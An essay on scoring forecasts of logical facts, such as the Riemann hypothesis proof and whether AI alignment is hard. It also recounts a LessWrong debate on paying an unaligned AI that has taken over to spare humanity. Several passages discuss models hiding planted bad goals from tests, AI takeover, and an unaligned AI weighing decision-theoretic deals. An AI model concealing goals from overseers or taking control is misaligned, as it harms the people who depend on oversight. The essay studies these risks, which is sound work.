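The usual way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, which is the average squared distance between each credence and the truth, so lower is better. The credences in this example are invented:

| Conjecture | Invented credence that it is true | Result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 0.9 | True | (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 |
| Unit distance conjecture | 0.9 | False | (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 |
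| Jacobian conjecture, three or more dimensions | 0.5 | False | (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 |
| **Average** | | | **0.36** |

This person would have done better by always answering 0.5, which expresses complete ignorance and scores 0.25. Almost all of their score comes from one confident mistake.

Three conjectures are far too few to show that the person's credences were bad. If claims they give 90% turn out true 90% of the time, independently of one another, then at least one of any two such claims will be false 19% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated person would therefore score this badly or worse about once in five tries. A single good score is equally weak evidence that the credences were good. The 92% forecast for the Riemann hypothesis has a penalty of only 0.0064, but someone who had said 99.9% for no reason would have scored even better.

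Forecasters were much worse at predicting when the proof would come. In 2021, the median Metaculus forecast for settling the Riemann hypothesis was 2067, and in November 2025 it was still December 2059. Days before Alpöge's announcement, the central estimate was 2035, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). A month before that, Terence Tao had suggested 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a Claude model that gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window. Its biggest mistake, which it later acknowledged, was not treating the question itself as a sign that a proof might already exist.

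Whether the hypothesis is true is a logical fact, but the date of the proof also depended on how good AI systems became and who used them for what. People could correctly predict that the hypothesis was true and still be wrong about the date by decades. A forecast of the date is also much closer to what people usually mean by difficulty.

A credence can move in response to news and still be inaccurate. After the proof, the price in a real-money market on whether someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

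### Why settled conjectures may be untypical

A longer record would help only if the conjectures that people and AI systems settle resemble the ones that remain open. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them (about 9%) in October 2026. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and that 78 of the results (21%) are counterexamples.

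Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who discussed the unit distance result, notes that AI has done its best independent mathematics by going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. He also suggests that some famous problems have short solutions that nobody found because researchers had settled on the wrong answer. If so, conjectures that experts wrongly believed may be among the first that AI disproves.

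For example, suppose experts believe each of 1,000 conjectures with 90% confidence, and 900 are true, so the experts are well calibrated. An AI system then settles 5% of the true conjectures and 40% of the false ones, because a counterexample is often easier to find than a proof. That makes 45 proofs and 40 disproofs. Only 53% of the settled conjectures are true, so the experts look far too confident.

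The bias could also go the other way. According to Metaculus, if the Riemann hypothesis were false, the first counterexample would probably be too large for any computer search to reach. Such false conjectures tend to stay open, and experts who believe them are never scored as wrong. The calibration theorem for logical inductors doesn't remove either bias, because it applies to infinite sequences of claims, not to the few that someone has happened to settle. It is better to ask forecasters how likely a claim is to be true *given that someone settles it by a certain date*, as Metaculus did, because their answers then apply to the claims that will be scored.

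### A vague claim with mixed outcomes

"Alignment is hard" is usually too vague to test, because people rarely state the budget, methods and standard of success it depends on. A more definite claim would be "at least 10 of 100 training runs with this recipe and data will produce a model that keeps a planted bad goal after $1 million of safety training". Given a precise test for the bad goal, this is as exact as a conjecture about primes. But few people are worried about this particular recipe, and someone who is right about it could still be wrong about superintelligence.

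A broader measure would be how many times longer it would take to build highly capable AI if developers waited until they were 95% sure it was safe. A ratio of 1.1 would suggest an easy world, and a ratio of 3 a hard one. This measure is much closer to what people care about, but it compares how long development would take with and without waiting, and nobody can observe both.

The claim may also be impossible to score. A proof that no practical recipe works would have to cover recipes that nobody has thought of, and may never be found. If powerful AI goes badly enough, nobody may be left to score the claim. If it goes well, people will still disagree about whether alignment was easy, or was hard and they did the work needed to solve it.

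In the example of the cheap alignment method, too little effort can keep us from learning the mathematical fact of whether the method works. Suppose a person has a credence of 70% that it does. If developers spend too little to try it, the world is a hard one either way, so we can't use the outcome to judge whether 70% was a good credence. As with conjectures, the person can avoid this problem with a conditional forecast of whether the method will work *if developers spend enough to try it*, which is scored only if they do. But developers may be more willing to spend money on methods that look promising, so the scored cases could again be unrepresentative.

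For now, the best record would be people's forecasts about smaller systems. If someone's reasons for expecting a hard world also imply that next year's models will hide bad goals from a certain test, they can give a probability for that and get a score within a year. A good record on such questions is a reason to take their larger claim more seriously, but perhaps not a strong one, since someone could be right about whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and wrong about when it will be proved.

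### How an experiment can bear on a logical fact

We can check whether a credence responds to evidence without knowing the final answer. Suppose a researcher gives equal credence to a hard world, where a training recipe for very capable systems usually produces hidden bad goals, and an easy world, where it rarely does. One of these worlds is impossible, but the researcher doesn't know which.

The researcher then trains a small model with the same recipe and tests it for a hidden bad goal. They think that the test would find one with probability 0.8 in the hard world and 0.4 in the easy world. If it does find one, Bayes' theorem gives a new credence in the hard world of

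(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67.

If it doesn't, the credence falls to (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 0.25. The average of the two new credences, weighted by how likely each result is, is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as the starting credence. So the researcher can't choose an experiment that will, on average, make alignment look easier.

An experiment on contingent computer chips can be evidence about mathematics, just as a calculator's output can, because the results depend on mathematical facts that the researcher doesn't know in advance. The probability calculation works only because the researcher gives some weight to an impossible world.

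The difficult part is choosing 0.8 and 0.4. A pessimist might say that small models are too weak to have hidden goals in either world, and so give each result nearly the same probability in both. The experiment would then hardly change the pessimist's mind, which could be reasonable. But people can also invent such reasons after seeing the result. If both sides write down their probabilities before the experiment, everyone can check whether they later change their credences by the amount those probabilities imply.

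Repeating an experiment may add less evidence than it seems to. A second result that was independent of the first in each world would raise the researcher's credence from 0.67 to 0.80. But if the second model is almost a copy of the first, it will probably give the same result as the first in either world, so the credence should stay close to 0.67.

### Learning that a theory explains what we already knew

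Sometimes the new information is a derivation. Daniel Garber proposed giving "T entails E" its own credence to handle such cases, where T is a theory and E is something people have already observed. Everyone's credence in E is already 1, so E can't raise anyone's credence in T. The new information is that T entails E.

Garber added one rule about entailment to the usual axioms: a person can't give any credence to a case where T and X are true but E is false. Garber then proved that someone can follow this rule and still be uncertain about X. By Bayes' theorem, learning X raises their credence in T whenever they thought X more likely if T is true than if it is false. This shows that a derivation can support a theory, but not that it always does.

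For example, let T be a precise theory on which training favours the simplest goal that fits the data, and let E be the old result that a system trained on a video game learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. A researcher has a credence of 0.2 in T. They think an attempt to derive E from T would succeed with probability 0.6 if T is true and 0.1 if it isn't. When the attempt succeeds, their credence in T rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 0.6. If T makes hard worlds more likely, their credence in a hard world should rise too, even though nobody has trained a new system.

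A theorist who already knows E can easily abuse this by adjusting the assumptions of T until the derivation works. If that would succeed 40% of the time for a false theory, the same discovery raises the credence only to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or about 0.27. Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit was impressive partly because general relativity left little room for such adjustments, whereas theories about why networks generalise usually leave far more.

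### When the uncertainty seems too deep for a number

Some well-informed people think a hard world is very unlikely and others think it almost certain. They have mostly read the same papers, so we can't say that one side should defer to the other because it has more evidence. They disagree about which comparisons to trust. Some extrapolate from today's language models, some from human evolution and some from theories of rational agents, and there is little direct evidence for any of these approaches.

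The main argument for giving no number at all is that the difficulty of alignment looks more like uncertainty than risk. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921. People can work out the odds of a risk, such as a bet on a roulette wheel, but not of an uncertainty. Alignment has no set of similar past cases in which to count failures, and no agreed model that gives the odds. An exact figure like 40% may also make listeners think someone has measured it.

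A person who finds this convincing can give a range instead. Suppose they consider any credence in a hard world from 10% to 80% reasonable, and the experiment on the small model finds a hidden bad goal. Applying Bayes' theorem to each end gives a new range of 18% to 89%. The range is still wide, but it has moved with the evidence. If they instead start with every credence between 0% and 100%, the new range is the same as the old one, and no experiment of this kind will ever narrow it, which seems worse than false precision.

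A single probability can also show how deep the uncertainty is, through how easily new evidence changes it. After a thousand tosses of a fair coin, one more toss should hardly affect anyone's credence in heads. The researcher with the small model also began at 50%, but one result moved them to 67%. A range seems the more honest answer to a vague question like "Is alignment hard?", but a claim about a particular recipe and test should get a single number, because someone can later score it.

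### Research that aims to measure the difficulty

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, suggested in *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* that researchers should explicitly aim to "generate evidence of difficulty". People who decide how fast to develop AI need to know how hard safety is. Dai argues that if they are too cautious, they take resources from other important work, and billions of people could die unnecessarily while the world waits for safe systems. If they aren't cautious enough, they could cause a catastrophe. These decision-makers get most of their evidence from safety researchers, few of whom have thought about how to produce and communicate it.

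On this view, working on a problem that looks hopeless can be worthwhile, because a serious attempt that fails is evidence that the approach tried is hard. Dai's list of possible evidence includes technical arguments, consensus in the field, how optimistic researchers sound, and visible progress relative to the resources spent.

The Riemann hypothesis shows why it matters to count the resources devoted to a problem. In May 2026, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) quoted the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that "nothing is happening, and I don't really expect anything to happen". Six months later there was a proof. Hardly anyone had been working on the problem, so the lack of progress was weak evidence about whether a determined attempt with new tools would succeed. The same could be true of approaches to alignment that only a few people have tried.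 But the specialists had largely stopped trying because they had no good ideas, which was real evidence that the problem was hard with the tools they had.

Dai also lists ways that evidence from researchers could mislead. People who think AI safety is either trivial or hopeless tend to choose other careers, and those who stay have jobs and reputations that depend on the problem being hard but not too hard. Both effects push the opinions of safety researchers towards the middle, so if a survey found that most of them expected moderate difficulty, their agreement would partly reflect selection and incentives.

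Experiments are less exposed to these biases, but the ones developers most want to run may provide little evidence about difficulty. Suppose that a new method for making chatbots polite would succeed with probability 0.95 in an easy world and 0.90 in a hard one. Someone who gave the hard world a 50% probability beforehand should still give it 49% after a success. To measure difficulty, researchers would do better to look for experiments that would probably turn out differently in the two worlds, even if the results don't help anyone align a system.

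## How decisions change when a risk is mathematical rather than physical

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of a catastrophe, the right decision might depend on whether mathematics or luck determines the outcome. Wei Dai gave an example in *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (2019). It assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some Everett branch.

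Dai imagines that a powerful being appears in every branch that contains some version of you, and offers the same choice in each:

- **Option A:** the being destroys the universe if the trillionth digit of pi equals the trillionth digit of e, another mathematical constant.
- **Option B:** the being destroys the universe if a quantum device that generates a random digit returns 0.

For someone who hasn't calculated the digits, both options carry a 10% risk. Under option B, a tenth of the branches end and the rest continue. Under option A, the two digits either match in every branch or differ in every branch, so the branches all continue or all end. Dai prefers option B because it can't destroy all the branches.

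The risk in option A is a *logical risk*, which turns on an unknown logical fact and so is shared by all histories. Option B carries a *physical risk*, whose outcome varies between histories. Dai sorts some more realistic dangers in the same way:

| Logical risks | Physical risks |
|---|---|
| AI safety requires solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophy is and how it makes progress | A global nuclear war |
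| AI safety requires very difficult global coordination | A natural pandemic |
| Dangerous synthetic biology is easy | An asteroid strike |
| | AI safety doesn't require very difficult coordination, but people still fail to coordinate well enough, for idiosyncratic reasons |

Failed coordination can be either kind of risk. If safety requires a treaty that hardly any version of humanity would sign, nearly every branch fails for the same reason. If a modest agreement would be enough, some branches reach one and others fail to because of a badly timed election. People in a branch where the talks collapse may not be able to tell which case they are in.

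One commenter objected that asteroid strikes belong with the mathematical risks, because an asteroid about to hit Earth is on the same course in all the branches that split off recently. But asteroids are in different places in branches that split off long enough ago. A logical fact is the same in every branch, no matter how early the branch split off.

### Diminishing returns across branches

Another commenter offered an argument for Dai's preference. Suppose there are M branches, with N happy people in each branch that survives, and let U(x) be the value of having x happy people in all the branches together. A 50% physical risk leaves half the branches, so its value is

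U(MN/2).

A 50% logical risk leaves all of them or none, so its expected value is

½U(0) + ½U(MN).

If each extra person adds less value than the one before, the physical risk is better. For example, let U(x) be the square root of x and let MN be 100. The physical risk is worth √50, or about 7.07, and the logical risk is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. A physical risk of 75% would leave 25 people, and √25 is also 5. Someone with these values would therefore consider a 75% physical risk and a 50% logical risk equally bad.

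Dai asked how much extra risk we should accept under option B before the two options become equally good. With the same square root, option A is worth 0.9 × √100 = 9. Option B is also worth 9 if its physical risk leaves 81 of the 100 people, since √81 = 9. The risk in option B could therefore rise from 10% to 19%.

If U is linear, so that every person adds the same value, both 50% risks are worth 50 and there is no difference between them. The commenter thought their values were not linear, because they cared more about some humans existing than about there being more of them.

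The argument depends on diminishing returns on the total across all branches, and many people who accept diminishing returns within one world may not accept that. They could value each branch separately and average the results, in which case a 50% risk of either kind halves the value. The argument also requires the other branches to be real. If there is only one history, option B is an ordinary 10% chance of losing everything and is no better than option A.

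Accepting both assumptions can have strange consequences. Suppose that exactly one of two alignment methods works, that developers can try only one, and that they think the first has a 60% chance of being the one that works and the second 40%. If they choose the first method in every branch, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If they let a quantum coin decide, half the branches survive whichever method works, and the value is 7.07. The coin turns a logical risk into a physical one. It also reduces the chance of survival in each branch from 60% to 50%, which would be very hard to justify to the people living there.

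### Whether anyone could simulate an impossible world

A sceptic in the same discussion imagined two koalas in separate rooms. In the first case, both die with probability ½ and otherwise both survive. In the second, one of them, chosen at random, certainly dies. The sceptic asked why the second case should be better, since the expected number of deaths is the same.

One suggestion was that people imagine a door between the rooms. If all the animals in one room die, animals from the other can come through and repopulate it, which can't happen if both rooms are empty. A door between Everett branches would make physical risks less serious in the same way. To do the same for logical risks, a door would have to connect a possible world with an impossible one.

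Nobody can build either kind of door now, but a far more advanced civilisation might build both by simulating what is on the other side. If a very large universe contains simulations of possible and impossible worlds, and a logical fact dooms humanity in all the possible ones, versions of us in the impossible ones might still escape into the larger universe. A logical risk would then be no worse than a physical risk of the same size.

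Dai made two objections. The first is that some impossible worlds seem impossible to simulate. If AI safety does require solving metaphilosophy, for example, it is unclear how anyone could simulate a world where it doesn't. The second is that even if someone could simulate a world with a different trillionth digit of pi, only some of the reasons for simulating possible worlds would apply to it.

The reply was that advanced AI systems will have to think about impossible worlds anyway. For instance, a system may ask what would happen if it researched a theory and the theory turned out to be useless for its purpose. Either the world where the theory is useless or the one where it is useful may be impossible, and the system has to consider both before it knows which.

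However, a system can think about a world without creating anyone who lives in it. The impossible worlds that logicians use are lists of sentences, which contain no people who could escape. A simulation with people in it has to calculate what happens to them. The simulator could make every simulated computer report a false digit of pi, but the people would then live in a possible world with unreliable computers. Similarly, a simulator could secretly replace each misaligned AI with a well-behaved one, but anyone who escaped would bring out an alignment method that doesn't work. Dai's argument seems to be the stronger one in this exchange.

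### A 20% chance and 20% of the branches

The distinction mattered again in 2024, in an argument about whether successful civilisations could rescue failed ones. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi proposed that if humanity succeeds at alignment, it should simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. If an unaligned AI took over a simulated Earth but left its people alone, the simulators would give it ten real planets. An unaligned AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in such a simulation, so it too has a reason to give up one planet in the hope of getting ten.

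Matolcsi says that this is basically a trade between branches, in which those that succeed pay for the survival of people in those that fail. Whether they can afford it depends on how many failed branches there are for each successful one. Nate Soares, who doubted the plan, pointed out that a 20% chance of success isn't the same as success in 20% of branches:

| What the 20% chance depends on | Branches that succeed | Failed branches for each success |
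|---|---|---|
| Luck that varies between branches | 20% | 4 |
| A logical fact that turns out well (20% likely) | Nearly all | Almost none |
| A logical fact that turns out badly (80% likely) | Almost none | Perhaps trillions |

If luck decides whether alignment succeeds, a successful branch can rescue failed ones with a tiny share of its resources. Matolcsi estimates that sparing humanity might delay an AI's expansion into space by a year, losing it at most one part in 100 million of the resources it could reach. A successful branch with four failed ones to save would therefore need to offer about four parts in 100 million of its own resources, plus something extra to make the deal attractive. If a logical fact decides, nearly all branches succeed or nearly all fail, so either very few need rescue or very few can provide it.

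### What 2⁻⁷⁵ stands for

Soares gives the example of a humanity that is 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success, so it survives in a 2⁻⁷⁵ share of branches. Matolcsi took this share as an estimate and thought it far too low, but Soares had chosen it as a threshold. At that share, about 40 billion trillion branches fail for every one that succeeds. If the AI values all matter equally, the survivors would have to give up that many stars to secure one star for each failed branch, which Soares put at roughly everything they could ever own. With a smaller share, they couldn't secure even one star per failed branch.

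Soares separately guessed that the true share was far below 2⁻⁷⁵, but that guess assumed that a population fails, and counted only branches whose survivors those people would regard as themselves. Soares expected branches that split off earlier to do much better. 75 well-chosen quantum events starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough to save a doomed Earth, because they could change who was born. Soares's best guess, which Soares said was not thought through in detail, was that 75 events starting in 2024 would not be enough.

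Survivors are more common in histories that split from ours earlier, but they have less reason to help us. People whose history split from ours last year would be almost the same people as us and might remember us, but if we are doomed, nearly all of them are too. Many more people may survive in histories that split from ours centuries ago, but they would have a vast number of failed civilisations to consider and little reason to pick ours.

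Matolcsi found it hard to believe that so little depended on luck, even over five years. A nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt AI chip development, or El Salvador might legalise designer-baby experiments that turn out to work.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to put a lower limit on the role of luck by using Soares's own career:

1. Suppose that Soares is 35, and that if Soares had never existed, the probability of an AI takeover would be higher by 1 in 10 billion.
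2. A small quantum event 35 years ago could have determined whether someone like Soares was born.
3. So one quantum event can change the risk by at least 1 in 10 billion, and 75 of them can presumably change it by more.

One in 10 billion is almost 4 trillion times as large as 2⁻⁷⁵. Greenblatt then made a similar estimate for the last ten years. Quantum events in that period could no longer change whether Soares existed, but they might prevent an illness and so add a week of work. If a career lasts 20 years, a week is about 1/52 × 1/20 of it, which reduces the estimate from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 10 trillion.

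Greenblatt acknowledged that the 1 in 10 billion is an average over logical facts that nobody knows, some of which would make Soares's work useless. This seems to undermine the argument. Suppose that in half of the cases someone considers, the problem is hopeless and Soares makes no difference, while in the other half Soares reduces the risk by 1 in 5 billion. The average is still 1 in 10 billion, but in the hopeless half, which is the half Soares was talking about, the share of branches that survive could be 2⁻²⁰⁰.

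### Whether a settled outcome makes safety work pointless

Matolcsi also asked why Soares worked on AI safety at all. Quantum events determine which people are conceived. If all the quantum events of the last 50 years could change the probability of success by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, then the birth of any one researcher changed it by no more than that. That researcher would do more good by buying malaria bed nets.

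Soares replied by asking whether you would give up on a completely deterministic universe if you didn't know whether it was going to live or die. The implied answer is no, which seems right as far as it goes. A student's exam result may be fixed in advance because the student is certain to study, and the studying still matters. Similarly, if people work hard on alignment in nearly every branch and succeed because of it, the outcome depends a great deal on their work even though it hardly depends on luck.

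Matolcsi's argument is stronger against the importance of any single person. If the outcome would almost never have changed had different people been born, then no single researcher was essential. Matt MacDermott suggested that a researcher could still think of the work as many people think of voting, where one vote almost never decides an election but many votes together do.

Soares's other answer was that the tiny share applies only if Earth is already doomed, and that the worlds where choices make a difference are the ones that give people a reason to act. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is hopeless, a 40% chance that it will succeed whatever they do, and a 10% chance that it could go either way. A research programme that raises the share of surviving branches from 40% to 60% in the last case raises the overall chance of survival by 0.1 × 20, or 2 percentage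 points. That is a very large benefit, even though the programme is 90% likely to make no difference.

Soares agreed that quantum luck matters much more over decades than over years. Matolcsi also ended with a more modest claim, that safety work could be worth doing even if only one branch in a billion survived. But the survivors would then find it hard, Matolcsi said, to trade for everyone else's survival.

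### Insurance between civilisations

If humans survive in too few branches, alien civilisations might still help. Greenblatt defended a kind of mutual insurance, in which every civilisation that aligns its AI gives resources to unaligned AIs elsewhere in return for sparing their makers. The members wouldn't need to meet or sign anything. Each would contribute only if it aligned its own AI, after working out which others would have done the same had they succeeded.

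Greenblatt took Soares's probability of an AI takeover to be about 85% and considered all the civilisations that Soares would judge about as competent as ours. Greenblatt expected more than 0.1% of them to keep control even in the worst tenth of cases, where the logical facts about alignment are bad. Greenblatt's own quick guesses were a 35% probability of a takeover and about 30% of civilisations surviving in the worst tenth of cases.

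Using Matolcsi's price of a hundred-millionth of a universe for each rescue, we can work out what the members would pay:

| Civilisations that succeed | Failures for each success | Cost to each survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 2.3 | About 0.000002% of its resources |
| 0.1% | 999 | About 0.001% of its resources |
| 1 in 10 billion | About 10 billion | 100 times everything it has |

So the insurance could work even if the vast majority of its members fail, but not if failure is almost universal. Greenblatt accepted that a surviving share of 1 in 10 billion would be "rough from a trade perspective".

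Soares expected failures to be much more closely linked. Soares put a lot of probability on cases where a far more competent civilisation could solve alignment but ours is far from able to. In those cases, all the civilisations that seem about as competent as ours would fail together, and adding aliens to the pool would help little more than adding other branches of human history from the last 12,000 years. An insurer faces the same problem with floods. It can cover house fires because only a few customers have one each year, but a single flood may destroy every house it insures.

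A more competent civilisation could pay, but Soares doubted that it would join, just as people don't share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumour "the size of a grapefruit". Greenblatt replied that everyone might have joined at the age of ten, before anyone smoked. In another of Greenblatt's examples, everyone in a selfish society has a 1 in 10 chance of one day owning a galaxy. At the age of ten, they agree that those who become rich will give up a millionth of their wealth to provide the others with excellent health care, which would be a very good deal for almost everyone.

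This answers the objection about who would join, but not the one about shared failure. The galaxy scheme works because a tenth of the people actually become rich. If one unknown fact made everybody rich or everybody poor, nobody could pay for the health care when people needed it.

Soares also argued at first that survivors couldn't tell the civilisations that really failed from plausible ones that never existed. Suppose one branch in a billion (about 2⁻³⁰) survives, and the survivors are left with 2⁵⁰ candidates for each real civilisation. To secure one star for each failed civilisation, a surviving branch would have to give up 2³⁰ × 2⁵⁰ = 2⁸⁰ stars, 32 times the roughly 2⁷⁵ it could own. Matolcsi later persuaded Soares that this was a mistake, while they were negotiating a bet. For one thing, a successful civilisation could look for nearby species about to release an unaligned AI, and make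 its offer there. In a comment under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares conceded the point but still expected any rescue to depend largely on what the aliens wanted, and so to be strange rather than pleasant.

### When a digit of pi replaces the coin

If a logical fact dooms every civilisation, only the AI that took over has any resources left. It might still spare people in return for what they would have given it if the fact had been different. Greenblatt compared such deals to a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*.

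In the puzzle, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it expects you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After heads, paying just costs you $100.

In the logical version, a digit of pi replaces the coin. If an odd digit counts as heads and the digit is odd, the world where you would have received $10,000 is impossible. A person who chose a policy before calculating the digit would still want a policy of paying.

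An unaligned AI could reason in the same way. Suppose that before it works out the logical facts, it gives alignment a 15% chance of succeeding. If alignment succeeds, humanity will give ten planets to the AI that would otherwise have taken over. If alignment fails, the AI has to leave one planet alone. The policy of sparing people has an expected gain of 0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.65 planets, so it looks worthwhile. Once the AI knows that alignment was bound to fail, the policy only loses it a planet.

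Soares thought that the predictor is paying you to make a decision that doesn't depend on the digit, and that you should accept if the payment is worth more to you than using the digit would be. He didn't think that agents should always honour whatever they would have agreed to when they knew less. Ignoring the digit may be fine when it is a remote digit of pi, but a civilisation's competence is closely tied to how well it reasons. A deal that requires a competent civilisation to ignore this would fail if the civilisation examined the terms carefully.

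James Faville answered that the aligned AI of a successful civilisation would make the decision, not present-day humans, and that its ability to reason needn't depend on how competent its makers were. It could take their physical history into account while ignoring the logical facts that determine whether such a history ends well. The relevant number would then be close to the 15% that people can estimate in advance, not 2⁻⁷⁵. Faville guessed that if alignment fails and nothing requiring fewer resources saves humanity, there is a 30% chance that some insurance trade does so to a substantial extent.

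This is a high number for a plan that relies on an unaligned AI following a disputed theory of rational choice. Updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed, is the best-known theory that recommends paying in the puzzle. In the 2024 discussion, Dai still thought it better than any other specific approach, but no longer fully endorsed it because of its open problems. Greenblatt warned that the insurance could go wrong in many ways, and Matolcsi thought an AI might kill a great many people while taking over, even if it meant to spare the rest.

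Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the debate took place, doubted that any of this should change what people do now. A civilisation can only help others with resources it controls, so the more often alignment succeeds, the more there is to trade. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future should therefore try to make alignment succeed, just as they would without insurance. For someone who cares mainly about the people alive today, the insurance could make a failed alignment attempt less frightening, but much less so if alignment fails for the same mathematical reason for everyone who might have helped.
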